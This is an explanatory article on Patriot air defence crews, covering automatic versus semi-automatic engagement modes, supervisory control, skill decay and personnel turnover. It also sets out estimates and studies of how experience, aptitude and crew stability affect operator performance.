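# Skill decay, personnel rotation and operator experience in automated air defence units

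## What the crew of an automated air defence system does

An automated air defence system links radar, computers and guided missiles to find, track and shoot down aircraft or missiles with little human action. A few soldiers at consoles monitor the system and stop it when it is about to fire at the wrong target. How well they can do this depends on their experience, how long they stay in the job, and how much of their training they have lost through lack of practice. Much of the published research on these crews concerns Patriot, which the US Army has fielded since the mid-1980s.

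Public knowledge of Patriot's operating modes and their risks comes largely from one team at the US Army Research Laboratory, led by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked around the system for more than 35 years. A separate study for the US Army Research Institute, *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (2017), covers the crews. For that study, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings interviewed 55 trainers and leaders and watched two battalions go through pre-deployment certification exercises.

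### Who sits where

A Patriot battery, the basic firing unit, has one radar, eight launchers and a truck-mounted cabin called the engagement control station. The launchers are remotely operated, and three people in the cabin fight the air battle. Graves and colleagues recorded the ranks that normally fill these three posts and the ranks they actually found there.

| Post | Main work | Usual rank | Ranks seen on duty |
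|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical control officer | Runs the crew, talks to battalion, makes the firing decision | Lieutenant or warrant officer | Lieutenants only |
| Tactical control assistant | Works the tracks with the officer, readies the launchers, presses the "engage" switch | Sergeant or staff sergeant | Specialists (the grade below sergeant); in one case a private |
| Communications operator | Handles reports and logs critical actions | Junior enlisted soldier or sergeant | Privates first class and specialists |

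So the person in a position to fire was often at least one grade below the intended rank. The researchers saw only a few units, and the pattern may not hold across the Army, but nothing in the Army's publicity contradicts it. In the Fort Sill Tribune's *MOS 14E* (2019), an article on the enlisted specialty that supplies the assistants, an instructor said that "an 18-year-old Soldier" in the specialty can take charge of the weapon.

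The division of labour between officer and assistant is looser than it appears in the table. Graves and colleagues found that in proficient crews each learned the other's duties, and the two often worked over each other's shoulders. The communications operator, who is technically not an air defender, sometimes took over a minor task or reminded the other two of something they had missed. A battery needs at least two certified crews to count as ready, and round-the-clock duty in eight-hour shifts can require three.

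A battalion controls several batteries from a similar cabin, called the information and coordination central. According to the Army field manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, it has two consoles, one for a tactical director and one for a tactical director assistant, and a panel between them that displays the status of every battery. Senior warrant officers whom Graves and colleagues interviewed had served as tactical directors. Sergeants may hold the assistant's post on the way to becoming warrant officers. An Air Force authority above the battalion can permit or forbid shots.

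### One engagement, from detection to intercept

The radar searches its sector, detects an object and starts a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. The system then classifies the track as an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. The next step, identification, labels the track friendly, hostile or unknown.

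*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a cycle in which the radar detects and classifies objects, and people then apply outside information and context. The tactical control officer has already entered some of that context into the computer, in the form of the current air defence plan, the airspace control orders and other instructions from higher headquarters. Some arrives by voice or data link. In White's US military feature *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*, a lieutenant said her crew relies heavily on communication because higher echelons tell it what is and is not a threat. She said the crew can have "as little as 30 seconds" to decide.

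If the decision is to fire, the assistant brings the launchers from standby to operate and presses the switch. The computer sends the launch command, the radar picks up the missile, and a two-way data link lets the computer steer it towards the target until the missile's own seeker takes over. Older Patriot missiles explode close to the target, while the newer PAC-3 type strikes it directly. The operator can abort the missile in flight.

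The crew becomes involved after the machine has labelled the object. If the label is wrong, every later step relies on it unless someone in the cabin or at the other end of the data link catches the error.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

Patriot has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Detection, tracking and guidance work much the same way in both.

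*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step five, the computer carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves. At step six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. Patriot's two modes closely match these adjacent steps, but Hawley considers the gap between them large. In his account, automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic while it runs.

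Hawley traces that logic to Safeguard, an older system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles. Once a person authorised Safeguard to engage, the computer ran the battle, which he considers reasonable for a nuclear exchange at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace shared with friendly aircraft, where mistaken identity is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance to units was not to use automatic mode.

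Ballistic missiles reduced the crew's role in each engagement. Patriot crews first fired at them in the 1991 Gulf War, in automatic mode. According to Hawley, such an engagement is too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. When many missiles arrive together, a crew that approves every shot may fall behind. The consequences of hesitating also affect the choice of mode. Graves and colleagues point out that shooting down a friendly aircrew, though terrible, does not compare with letting a weapon of mass destruction reach a city.

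Crews of other systems face this kind of pressure too. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay on hypersonic weapons for a NATO air power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) prefer "management by consent", in which the machine waits for approval, because it keeps the operator actively engaged. They make an exception for cases where the reaction time approaches zero. Ballistic missile defence often comes close to that, and the argument for using automatic mode there is strong. But a crew that uses automatic mode relies on the computer to identify ballistic missiles correctly. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft after the system reported missiles that did not exist.

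Other systems divide the work between operators and computers differently. Hawk, the American ground-based missile system that came just before Patriot, gave its operators somewhat less computer support than Patriot does in semi-automatic mode, and they stayed directly involved in each engagement. On warships with Aegis, the US Navy's combination of radar, computers and missiles, a team shares the work. After the crew of one such ship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the Navy spent more than ten years studying how such teams make decisions. Hawley and Mares (2007) summarise this research in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*. They report that decisions depend above all on how well operators understand the situation, which rests on technical and tactical expertise, and that training must prepare the team as well as each member.

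### Supervisory control and what it leaves to people

In supervisory control, the machine carries out the task while a person sets goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Patriot in automatic mode is a clear example. Hawley classes semi-automatic mode as in-the-loop control because a person still makes the key decision, but he treats the two types of control as regions on a continuum. Even in semi-automatic mode, the crew depend on the computer for almost everything they know about a track.

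According to Hawley and colleagues, Sheridan lists five functions that remain with the human: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience. In a Patriot cabin, the first two consist largely of entering orders and plans and choosing the mode. Monitoring takes up most of a shift. Intervention is rare and brief, and means holding fire or aborting a missile already launched. Learning makes sound intervention possible by giving the operator a working idea of how the system behaves and where it goes wrong.

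An operator has to notice a bad classification before overriding it. Experts who spoke to Graves and colleagues said this comes up when friendly and enemy tracks merge on the display, when a track's data do not fit its label, or when a threatening type of aircraft appears in a corridor and at an altitude reserved for friendly traffic. The crew may have as little as half a minute to see the mismatch, decide whether to believe the machine or the contrary evidence, and act.

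Hawley's team argues that the crew's job is not simple, even though it takes only a few switches. Their argument is roughly that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then leave a person in place to overrule the machine when it is wrong. Hawley and Mares call this a Catch-22, since the supervisor can do this only by knowing what the correct behaviour would have been. Automation takes over the handling of equipment and much of the rule-following, which leaves the crew with the work that no rule covers.

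Even switching a launcher from standby to ready can require an understanding of the system's modes. A battery in automatic mode will not fire while its launchers are in standby. If an operator returns a launcher to ready while the system holds a track it has classified as hostile, the system may engage at once. An operator who has forgotten the mode, or never fully understood how the two settings interact, can therefore launch a missile when they meant only to prepare the launcher.

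Crews must also decide quickly. Hawley and Mares draw on research by the psychologist Gary Klein suggesting that experts under time pressure recognise a pattern they have met before, recall what worked, run it through in their heads and act, rather than listing and comparing options. A novice has no stock of such patterns, and thirty seconds is too short to reason the problem out from first principles. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

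That claim comes from a single team and is partly an inference from general research on automation, but observations by Graves and colleagues independently support part of it. In the simulated air battles they watched, situations that called for a decision beyond prioritising tasks came up about once in every two battles. The rest of the work was procedural. A crew could therefore look fluent for most of an exercise without anyone learning how it would handle those situations.

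The crew may need less judgment because some decisions have moved up the chain of command. Graves and colleagues observed that restrictive rules of engagement turn some potential decisions into fixed procedures or requests for permission, and the Air Force has kept engagement authority over Patriot since 2003. The crew may have time to ask about an aircraft on a steady course, but Hawley notes that it often does not for a ballistic missile. An aircraft that the computer has mislabelled as a missile will seem just as urgent to the crew.

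### Terms used for crews and their skills

Hawley and Mares distinguish two kinds of expertise that crews must learn. Routine expertise is reliable performance in familiar situations where things are as they appear. Adaptive expertise is the ability to recognise and handle unfamiliar or misleading situations, such as a false track.

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill during a period without use or practice. The retention interval is the time between the last practice and the next use or test. Currency means having practised or performed a task recently enough for the rules to permit doing it, so a pilot or operator can lose currency even if no one has measured a loss of skill.

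Personnel turbulence is the frequent movement of people into, out of and between posts in a unit. Crew stability is how long the same people serve together in the same crew positions. A corporal in White's feature thought it "key to a crew developing a battle-rhythm". How often a unit goes abroad affects both. The usual measure of this is the deploy-to-dwell ratio, which compares a unit's time deployed with its time at its home station.

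Crew certification formally confirms that a crew has met a set standard and may take operational shifts, but several experts told Hawley's team that the entry-level Patriot certificate amounted to a learner's permit.

Meaningful human judgment is a decision on the use of force by someone with the knowledge, information, time and authority to decide otherwise. American air defence systems have long operated under a related requirement, "positive human control". According to Hawley, nobody has clearly defined it, and it can amount to "having a warm body at the system's control station". Meaningful human judgment is harder to achieve. A lieutenant with the authority to hold fire may not know how to tell a false track from a real one, and a veteran who could do so in a minute may have only a few seconds.

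## How long operators stay at the console

The Army publishes the length of Patriot operator courses, but how long operators then stay in a crew is harder to establish. The evidence is mainly career rules, the service histories of a few experts and one sample of 20 soldiers.

### Three ways into the cabin

According to the U.S. Army careers leaflet *Patriot Fire Control Enhanced Operator/Maintainer (14E)* (2018), enlisted operators do 10 weeks of basic training and 20 weeks of specialist training. Graves and colleagues found that most then start in other jobs in the battery's fire control platoon, in its command post or in another part of the battalion. A smaller number go straight to the consoles in the control cabins. Each unit fills its crew posts according to its vacancies, the commander's priorities, and the soldiers' aptitude and experience.

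A recruit who goes straight to a crew can arrive after about seven months in the Army. Soldiers normally reach the rank of specialist after about two years, so the specialists whom Graves and colleagues saw in the assistant's seat were probably in their early twenties. The private they saw there had probably served for less time.

Promotion to sergeant does not always end a soldier's time in the crew, but units also need sergeants to lead platoons and train others. One staff sergeant who advised Graves and colleagues had spent almost two years as an assistant, more than a year as a platoon sergeant and another year as a battery master gunner, planning gunnery training. Some experienced sergeants do return to the crew. Of nine students about to finish the Army's course for Patriot master gunners, seven expected to go back immediately to a control station or a trainer's job in a battery.

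New lieutenants take the shortest course, about 18 weeks. The first six cover leadership, planning and general fighting skills, and the remaining twelve are split between Patriot and short-range air defence. The Patriot part is brief because most new lieutenants go to units without the system. Those who join a Patriot battery lead a platoon and must also train and perform as tactical control officers, according to the U.S. Army's *Air Defense Artillery Branch* (2017), the career guide for the branch's officers.

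The guidance for lieutenants sets no minimum time at the console, whereas lieutenant colonels need at least 12 months in a key post to qualify fully for promotion. Lieutenants usually become captains after about four years, and commands count most for captains. Captains could once earn the same credit by serving as fire control officers, who link Patriot units with the air commanders authorising shots, but by 2017 this applied only to officers from the 2010 year group or earlier. An officer can therefore have a full career in air defence without returning to a battery console after the first few years. Some officers leave the branch. They can apply to transfer from their fourth year of service, and those on detail from another branch must ask to stay.

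Warrant officers start with far more experience. The Army selects them from mid-career sergeants, normally staff sergeants or above, and prefers candidates with at least two years as a tactical control assistant, a tactical director assistant or a maintenance supervisor. Those selected then take a 35-week course. Four new warrant officers whom Graves and colleagues interviewed had between six and 11 years of enlisted service, including long periods as assistants.

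A new warrant officer therefore usually knows the console much better than the lieutenant in charge of a crew. Yet the researchers saw only lieutenants in charge of crews, although several warrant officers had held that post earlier. Four warrant officers took part in the researchers' later training trial. Their recorded jobs included two standardization officers, who oversee crew standards, and one tactical director, but no tactical control officer. Judging by this small sample, many of the most experienced operators work at battalion level or above rather than in the battery cabin.

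### The few measurements of time in post

In the training trial, 20 Patriot soldiers from one brigade at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, also reported how long they had been in their current assignment, which is rarely measured. Thirteen were tactical control assistants.

The soldiers had been in their jobs for an average of 14.6 months, but few were close to that figure. Eleven had served six months or less, none between seven and 14 months, four between 15 and 24 months, and four between 30 and 61 months. One gave no usable answer. The sample is too small to represent the Patriot force, and it includes some people who did not work in a crew. It is still a direct count by researchers outside Hawley's team, and more than half of the group were new to their jobs.

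These are also unfinished stays. A soldier six months into a job may remain for another month or another three years. The careers of the experts who helped Graves and colleagues give a better idea of completed stays:

- A warrant officer who managed the Patriot Top Gun Course had spent almost five years as a tactical control assistant and two as a tactical control officer.
- An instructor on the warrant officers' basic course had spent two years as a tactical control officer and two as a tactical director, the latter spread over two battalions.
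- A newly qualified warrant officer had been a tactical control assistant for six months and a tactical director assistant for two years.

Two years at the console is a figure that comes up repeatedly. The researchers chose the people they studied for their expertise, so the average operator may well spend less time there than they did.

### What a tour length implies for a crew

The length of a tour affects how experienced the operators on shift are. If every operator stays in post for T months and arrivals are evenly spread through the year, operators at any moment are evenly distributed between their first month and their last. The share with less than x months in post is therefore x/T.

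The tour lengths in this table are assumptions, and the percentages follow from them.

| Assumed tour | Under 3 months in post | Under 6 months | Under 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 24 months | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 36 months | 8% | 17% | 33% |

The 12-month tour is realistic for some units. Soldiers posted without their families to South Korea, where the Army keeps Patriot units, have traditionally stayed for a year. The experts' careers suggest that 24 months is a reasonable guess for many other units.

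The Fort Bragg sample does not fit any row of the table. If all tours were the same length, they would have to last about 11 months for 55% of operators to have six months or less in post, yet eight of the 20 soldiers had already been there for 15 months or more. Tours may vary widely, with many people leaving quickly and a few staying for years. Alternatively, newcomers may arrive in batches, which would explain the gap between seven and 14 months. Batches are worse for a unit than the table suggests because they leave several crews inexperienced at the same time.

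Turnover also adds up across a crew. If a cabin's three operators each stay for 24 months and are assigned at random, there is a 58% chance that at least one has been there for less than six months. One of the three leaves about every eight months, and a battery with three such crews loses someone roughly every 12 weeks. The calculation leaves out illness, leave, courses and reshuffles between shifts, so the same three people will often serve together for less time than it implies.

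Longer tours reduce all these figures, but they also mean that fewer people pass through the crew. This leaves the Army with fewer former operators to draw on when it needs to fill gaps or expand in a war. Anyone badly suited to the job may also stay in it longer.

### Why people move

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley dates the loss of experience to the years after the 1991 Gulf War. He writes that apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the Army complacent and too ready to trust automatic mode, and that it then reduced its operating crews' experience and training. By 2017 it had not fully corrected either. The Army presumably saw experienced operators as an avoidable expense if the system could fight the battle itself.

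Hawley is a well-placed witness because he was working on air defence at Fort Bliss in 1992 and warned then against relying on automatic mode. But he gives no staffing figures from before or after the war. His earlier paper, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), also attributes inexperience in key battery and battalion posts to the air defence branch's "traditional" assignment practices, which makes it unclear how much of the practice began after 1991. The ranks recorded by Graves and colleagues support his view that crews were junior, but cannot show that they had once been more senior.

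His best-known remark on turnover comes from *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). While investigating the mistaken shootdowns of 2003, his team saw that Patriot units were "very turbulent places personnelwise". He named three causes of this turnover.

**Wartime demand.** The Army was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and some of the movement came from the need to support both wars.

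Operators in any army leave the console for routine reasons, such as being promoted, going on a course, falling ill or finishing their enlistment, though Hawley does not list these. A unit can plan for such departures but cannot prevent them all.

Hawley attributed "a considerable amount" of the personnel turbulence to the normal working of the Army's formal personnel system. He argued that the system makes it difficult to keep people in one position long enough to become competent. He estimated that even an intermediate level of skill takes several years of full-time work.

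Hawley did not measure how much each cause contributed. Turnover caused by the wars should have eased when they wound down, while turnover built into the personnel system would have continued. Six years later, in *Patriot Wars*, he still reported that operators did not stay in air battle roles long enough to become truly proficient, and he blamed routine personnel practices. Between 2014 and 2016, Graves and colleagues met a specialist whose unit had made him a battery trainer, partly because of "unit turbulence" and partly because he had a talent for teaching. Their finding is independent of Hawley's team and fits a lasting problem, but it does not rule out deployments as the cause, since Patriot units remained in heavy demand after American troops left Iraq in 2011.

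The 2017 officers' guide is better evidence for the third cause. It describes a system that deliberately moves officers through a series of assignments to prepare them for the next grade, and Army priorities drive the timing. This makes sense because a future battalion commander needs to understand logistics, planning and other weapons as well as the Patriot console. But the officer leaves the crew just as the experience gained there starts to become useful, and a beginner takes over.

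Other parts of Army air defence have a similar problem. In the U.S. Army's *Maintaining Air Superiority*, observers at a training centre in Germany report that turnover causes key planners in air defence units supporting brigades to miss later planning conferences and even the exercise itself. They discuss the Army's assignment cycle in explaining this turnover. These planners work under the same personnel system as Patriot crews.

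### Deployment strain and high retention

Deployments strained Patriot units long before the current shortage. Eidson's *Army unit wraps up last 15-month rotation here* describes a Fort Bliss battalion that went to the Gulf region in 2008 and stayed for nearly 15 months.

The US defence secretary's minimum deploy-to-dwell ratio is one to two, such as one year deployed followed by two at home. Major General Sean Gainey told Congress that every Patriot unit had fallen below it, Defense News reported in December 2023. The Army had spent most of a decade trying to reduce the strain, but global demand had undone most of the improvement. A few days later General James Rainey, head of Army Futures Command, said that "any air defender in the Army" was below one to one, which means spending more time deployed than at home.

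The strain was still severe in 2025. *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* (Trevithick, 2025) quotes the Army's vice chief of staff, General James Mingus, calling Patriot "our most stressed force element". Of 15 battalions, 14 were available, and one in the Middle East had been there for close to 500 days. With two days at home for each day deployed, it would need about 1,000 days at home. In April 2026, Task & Purpose reported that air defence soldiers were still among the Army's most frequently deployed troops, and that the Army was creating a new specialty partly to relieve them. The report doesn't give a ratio of deployed time to home time, so readers cannot tell from it whether conditions had improved since 2023.

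More time at home between deployments gives soldiers more rest, but it does not by itself preserve a crew's experience. Suppose again that tours last 24 months and deployments last one year. If a unit spends two years at home, everyone in a crew at the end of one deployment will have left before the next. With one year at home, about half will still be there. Units that spend longer at home therefore need longer tours for their crews to bring what they learned abroad to the next deployment. This assumes that people leave at a steady rate, but a unit may keep its crews while it is abroad and release many of them when it returns.

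Gainey also told Congress that the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, the largest American formation of its kind, had the highest retention among comparable formations in Army Forces Command, and that all air defence units were meeting the Army's retention goals. This counts against the idea that overworked air defenders were leaving the Army in unusual numbers.

Retention rates are a poor guide to how long operators stay at a console, because they measure only whether soldiers stay in the Army. An operator who re-enlists and becomes a platoon sergeant counts as retained, although the crew has lost an operator. The Army can therefore have high retention and high personnel turbulence at the same time. Retention still helps, since a former operator who remains in uniform can return to a crew later or train its new members.

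### Conscripts, small forces and warships

Israel relies heavily on conscripts in its air defence units. In recent years, compulsory service has lasted between two and a half and three years for most men, and about two years for most women. If a conscript serves for 30 months and spends six of them in training (an assumed figure), 24 remain for the console, the same as in the middle row of the table. A conscript crew can therefore be as experienced as a professional crew whose members move on after two years. However, conscripts leave when their service ends unless they sign on for longer. Israel can call former operators back as reservists, but they may have gone a long time without practice.

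The Dutch Patriot force is much smaller than the US Army's, and its professional soldiers are all based at Vredepeel. An operator who changes jobs within the force can stay at the same base and may later rejoin former colleagues. In 2025 the US Army had three of its 15 battalions assigned to the Indo-Pacific and one to Europe, so keeping every unit staffed means moving people between continents. A small force can be harder to keep deployed, though. The Netherlands withdrew its Patriots from Turkey in early 2015 after two years, citing the strain on people and equipment.

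Warships spread turnover across a larger team. Hawley's 2007 report describes an Army experiment with a battalion-level fire coordination centre, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The Army was implicitly accepting that two people in a van could no longer manage the air battle by themselves. If such a team has 12 members who each serve for 24 months, someone will leave every two months on average, more often than in a Patriot cabin, but 11 people who know the work will remain and can help the newcomer. When a tactical control officer leaves a Patriot crew, the assistant may be the only other trained air defender in the cabin. However, the Army would have to staff the larger team from the same overstretched force.

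## What experience, aptitude and a stable crew add to performance

Short tours weaken a Patriot unit only if operators keep improving after their first few months at the console. Hawley's team is confident that they do, based on a theory of how people decide under time pressure and on general estimates of how long expertise takes to develop. Other researchers have tested the assumption more directly, in simulated air battles with Patriot operators and in studies of tanks, aircraft and ships. They mostly found that experience helps, but the gain varies widely from task to task and is sometimes too small to detect.

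### How experts recognise a problem

In Klein's account, known as recognition-primed decision making, experts act on familiar patterns. The textbook way to make a military decision is to score every option against weighted criteria and pick the best total, but Hawley and Mares consider this largely a myth in real-time command.

In rough outline, the expert notices cues in a situation, such as a track's speed, height and position, and recognises a pattern in them from earlier cases. The pattern brings to mind an action script, a course of action that suited those cases. The expert then uses a mental model of how the system and the battle behave to imagine how the script would play out. If the result looks wrong, the expert tries another script.

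Operators draw on experience at each step. Suppose the computer labels a track as a ballistic missile, but the track appeared in an odd place and no other battery reports it. An operator who has seen false tracks may recognise one here, and will have a script ready, which is to hold fire briefly and ask battalion. A new operator who has seen only genuine missile tracks in drills sees the same symbol on the screen but has one pattern to match, and the script for that pattern is to shoot.

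Hawley and Mares connect this to the three levels of situation awareness, which are noticing what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A good display helps with noticing, but the operator's technical and tactical expertise largely determines understanding and projection.

Klein's theory explains why a crew needs experience, but not how much, or whether months on duty supply the right kind. He developed it partly by studying fire commanders, who usually find out how each fire ends. A Patriot operator who watches hundreds of correctly labelled tracks learns to expect the label to be right. More time at the console could therefore make the operator slower to doubt the machine, unless someone sets up cases in which the machine is wrong and explains them afterwards.

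### Five thousand hours, or ten thousand

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites two estimates of how long it takes to become an expert. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman estimated that a novice in any complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time effort, to become an entry-level expert. The psychologists Ericsson and Charness estimated that going from novice to expert takes 10,000 hours. Hawley's team attributes the gap to different definitions of an expert.

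Norman divides learning into three stages. In accretion, the learner collects facts. In tuning, long practice under a coach turns the facts into skill. In restructuring, the learner reflects on the work, compares cases and forms a better mental model. Hawley and Mares stress that the 5,000 hours are cumulative, so school courses and on-the-job training both count.

The estimate of 5,000 hours in two years works out to about 48 hours a week without leave. An operator who worked at that rate from the first day of the 20-week specialist course would reach the total about 19 months into the first tour. On a 24-month tour, only about one operator in five would have reached it at any given time, and on a 12-month tour nobody would. The 10,000-hour standard would take about four years at the same rate, longer than any of the tours assumed in the previous section.

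Even this calculation overstates practice, because it counts every working hour. Ericsson and Charness argue that skill comes from deliberate practice, not from experience alone. In deliberate practice, an instructor watches the learner, explains errors and sets the next exercise accordingly. Hawley's team found that more than half of the enlisted course dealt with maintenance, which leaves perhaps 360 hours on fighting the air battle. If an operator then got ten hours of deliberate practice a week, the total after a 24-month tour would be about 1,400 hours, and reaching 5,000 would take almost nine years at the console.

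Psychologists have since disputed such hour counts, because people reach the same standard after very different amounts of practice, and practice accounts for only part of the difference between good and average performers. Ericsson objected to the popular belief that 10,000 hours is a threshold. The figure was an average for a group of violinists, many of whom had practised less. Neither number comes from air defence, so both are best treated as orders of magnitude. They still make it implausible that a soldier becomes an expert within a few months.

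Hawley and colleagues asked subject matter experts how quickly an American soldier with no Patriot training could qualify for a crew. The experts estimated about eight months for a tactical control officer and nine for a tactical control assistant, including in each case as little as four months of training in the unit.

Israel took at least 31 months to train a tactical control officer for Patriot. A trainee began with four months of instruction, spent at least four more months observing and doing other battery duties, and then took a two-month advanced course. The best sergeants went on to seven months of officer training. They then spent a year in a unit, training mostly on simulators and not joining a crew on alert, and finished with two months of tactics. A conscript who followed this path would have little compulsory service left by the end, so the system depends on officers who serve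 longer.

American en route air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months of preparation. They spent four months at an academy with roughly two instructors for every student, then two to three years as apprentices. Controllers who moved to another centre had to repeat the apprenticeship, although experienced ones could finish it sooner. Hawley and colleagues do not claim that either model is right for the US Army. They compared only the length of preparation and did not test whether Israeli crews made better decisions than American ones.

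Evidence from outside Hawley's team suggests that American preparation was too short or too undemanding. In the Armed Forces Journal, Hawley quotes J. Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, whose office independently assesses whether weapons work when ordinary troops use them. After a user test of updated Patriot equipment, Gilmore concluded that the system was growing more complex and required more operator expertise than the Army's training standard called for. He did not say how much more, or whether longer tours or better courses would provide it. Hawley's team had noticed a similar shortfall in 2005 and 2006, when a unit preparing for an earlier software test completed its training events without meeting the performance objectives for individuals and crews.

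### Simulated air battles with 315 operators

The most direct measurement of what experience adds at a Patriot console is more than thirty years old. Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992) wrote *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators* to help the Army decide how able its Patriot recruits needed to be. They measured ability by score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which every enlisted recruit takes. The scores are percentiles, which the services group into categories I (the highest), II, IIIA, IIIB and IV. Category IIIA begins at the 50th percentile.

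A 2005 review by Jennifer Kavanagh for RAND, the research organisation that published the study, gives more of the figures. The 315 participants were 218 soldiers from Patriot units and 97 trainees in the Army's specialist course. They fought simulated air battles on a Patriot training device and took written knowledge tests. They defended a single point in one scenario, an area in another and both in a third, while a fourth took place at battalion level.

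The researchers scored how well operators protected the defended assets, how sparingly they used missiles, how many hostile aircraft they correctly destroyed, and whether the battery survived. They then estimated the separate contributions of AFQT score, months of experience as an operator, service in a unit rather than at the school, recent simulator training, and posting overseas or in the United States.

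The table gives the predicted results for operators in each AFQT category.

| AFQT category | Battle survival (score out of 100) | Hits on defended assets (out of 28) | Hostile aircraft destroyed (out of 78) | Missiles used for 10 correct kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 68 | 10 | 53 | 20 |
| II | 58 | 11 | 51 | 21 |
| IIIA | 46 | 12 | 48 | 22 |
| IIIB | 37 | 13 | 45 | 23 |
| IV | 26 | 14 | 42 | 24 |

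Orvis and colleagues concluded that a difference of one AFQT category affected performance at least as much as a year of operator experience or frequent training. On battle survival, a year of experience was associated with a gain of about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an operator from the middle of the group to ahead of about 57 in every 100. Scoring in the middle of category IIIA rather than the middle of IIIB, a difference of about 17 percentile points, was associated with a gain of 0.24 standard deviations. On protecting assets at a single point, a year of experience and a one-category difference were each worth roughly 0.2.

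These gains are modest in practice. A rise of one AFQT category meant about three more of 78 hostile aircraft destroyed and one fewer hit on a defended asset. A year of experience probably added only one or two kills, and the study was too small to rule out that it added none.

After AFQT score, operator and unit experience affected performance most consistently. The RAND review lists 13 combinations of outcome and scenario. Counting only estimates at least twice their standard error, AFQT score helped in 11 of them, belonging to a unit in seven, and months of experience in only three (survival, and the protection of assets in two of the scenarios). But the estimate for months of experience was positive in 12 of the 13, so it probably helped a little in almost every case.

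Belonging to a unit was associated with a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations in battle survival, as much as more than two years of additional experience. This suggests that an operator gains most in the first months after leaving the school. If so, short tours sacrifice less skill than they would if skill rose steadily, although a unit full of newcomers would perform much worse. However, soldiers in units may have done better for another reason, such as having handled real equipment. The researchers also fitted straight lines, in which the third month of experience adds as much as the thirtieth, so their analysis would not show any early surge.

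The study is more relevant to routine expertise than to adaptive expertise. Orvis and colleagues showed that an able novice could defend a site against hostile aircraft as well as a less able operator with a year's practice. They did not report separately how often operators mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy or fired at a false missile track, and did not show that an able novice could tell when Patriot had misclassified a track.

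### Experience, selection and good teaching

Experienced operators may perform better partly because those who stay in the job were better at it from the start. Orvis and colleagues compared different operators at one time and did not follow the same people as they gained experience. *Understanding and Managing Military Personnel Quality* (Horowitz, Roberts and Pechacek, 2019) reviews such research for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which works for the Pentagon. It concludes that experience strongly predicts better performance across the armed forces, but that few studies can show whether experience causes the improvement.

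For Patriot operators, the bias could overstate or understate the effect of experience. Units may quietly move weak operators to other work, which would make the remaining veterans better than experience alone would explain. But the Army also takes some of its best operators out of the cabin to become trainers, master gunners and warrant officers. That would leave a less able group of veterans at the console, and comparing them with newcomers would understate what they had learned.

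Aptitude may also matter less as soldiers gain experience. Horowitz and colleagues describe an analysis of Army units at the National Training Center in which AFQT scores predicted performance only among soldiers with less than 20 months of experience. Experience may make up for lower aptitude, or the lower scorers who stayed past 20 months may have had other strengths. If Patriot operators follow the same pattern, a recruit's test score matters most in units where operators don't stay long.

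Experience has a much larger effect in some settings than it had in the Patriot tests. RAND summarised two Air Force studies of staff who maintain ground equipment for aircraft. In one, counting supervision time, the most junior staff took about 2.4 times as many hours as the most senior to find faults, but only 1.5 times as many to clean and paint equipment to protect it from corrosion. In the other, inexperienced staff took 1.25 times as long as experienced staff on the easiest work and almost twice as long on the hardest.

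Patriot is highly automated and leaves its crew mainly with diagnosis, the kind of task on which senior staff outperformed junior staff in the maintenance shops. Experience would therefore help little in a simulated battle where the computer labels every track correctly, but it might help a lot in one with misleading tracks. None of the research that RAND reviewed made that comparison with Patriot crews.

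Fighter pilots also kept improving for years after they qualified. In simulated air combat, the predicted chance of shooting down the opponent rose from 35% at 500 career flying hours to 49% at 4,000, and the chance of being shot down fell from 14% to 3%. But pilots handle the aircraft continuously as they fly, so an hour of watching a quiet Patriot display is unlikely to teach as much as an hour of flying.

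Good teaching can sometimes improve performance more than years of experience. Horowitz and colleagues cite the Digital Tutor, a 16-week computer course for Navy information technicians that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA modelled on the methods of expert human tutors. In practical repair tests, its graduates did considerably better than recent graduates of the usual 35-week course, and they also outperformed technicians with an average of 9.2 years of experience in the fleet.

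That result, from a designed experiment, is hard to reconcile with the view that only long service produces expertise, and it should make the Army cautious about using time in post as a measure of skill. But a network fault has a definite cause that the technician can find, and instructors can set hundreds of such faults in a few weeks. An air battle is less certain. The designers of a Patriot course can include only the system errors they know about or can imagine, and Hawley's team argues that combat will produce others.

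### Newcomers and time together

Crew stability could improve performance beyond what individual experience adds, because people who serve together learn who checks what and when to speak up. Hawley and colleagues treat this as established and say that a crew needs time working together to form. Drawing on research by the psychologist Steve Kozlowski, they describe an effective team as one that is coherent, learns as a group and adjusts its roles as circumstances change. They give no measurements of how long a Patriot crew needs to become such a team.

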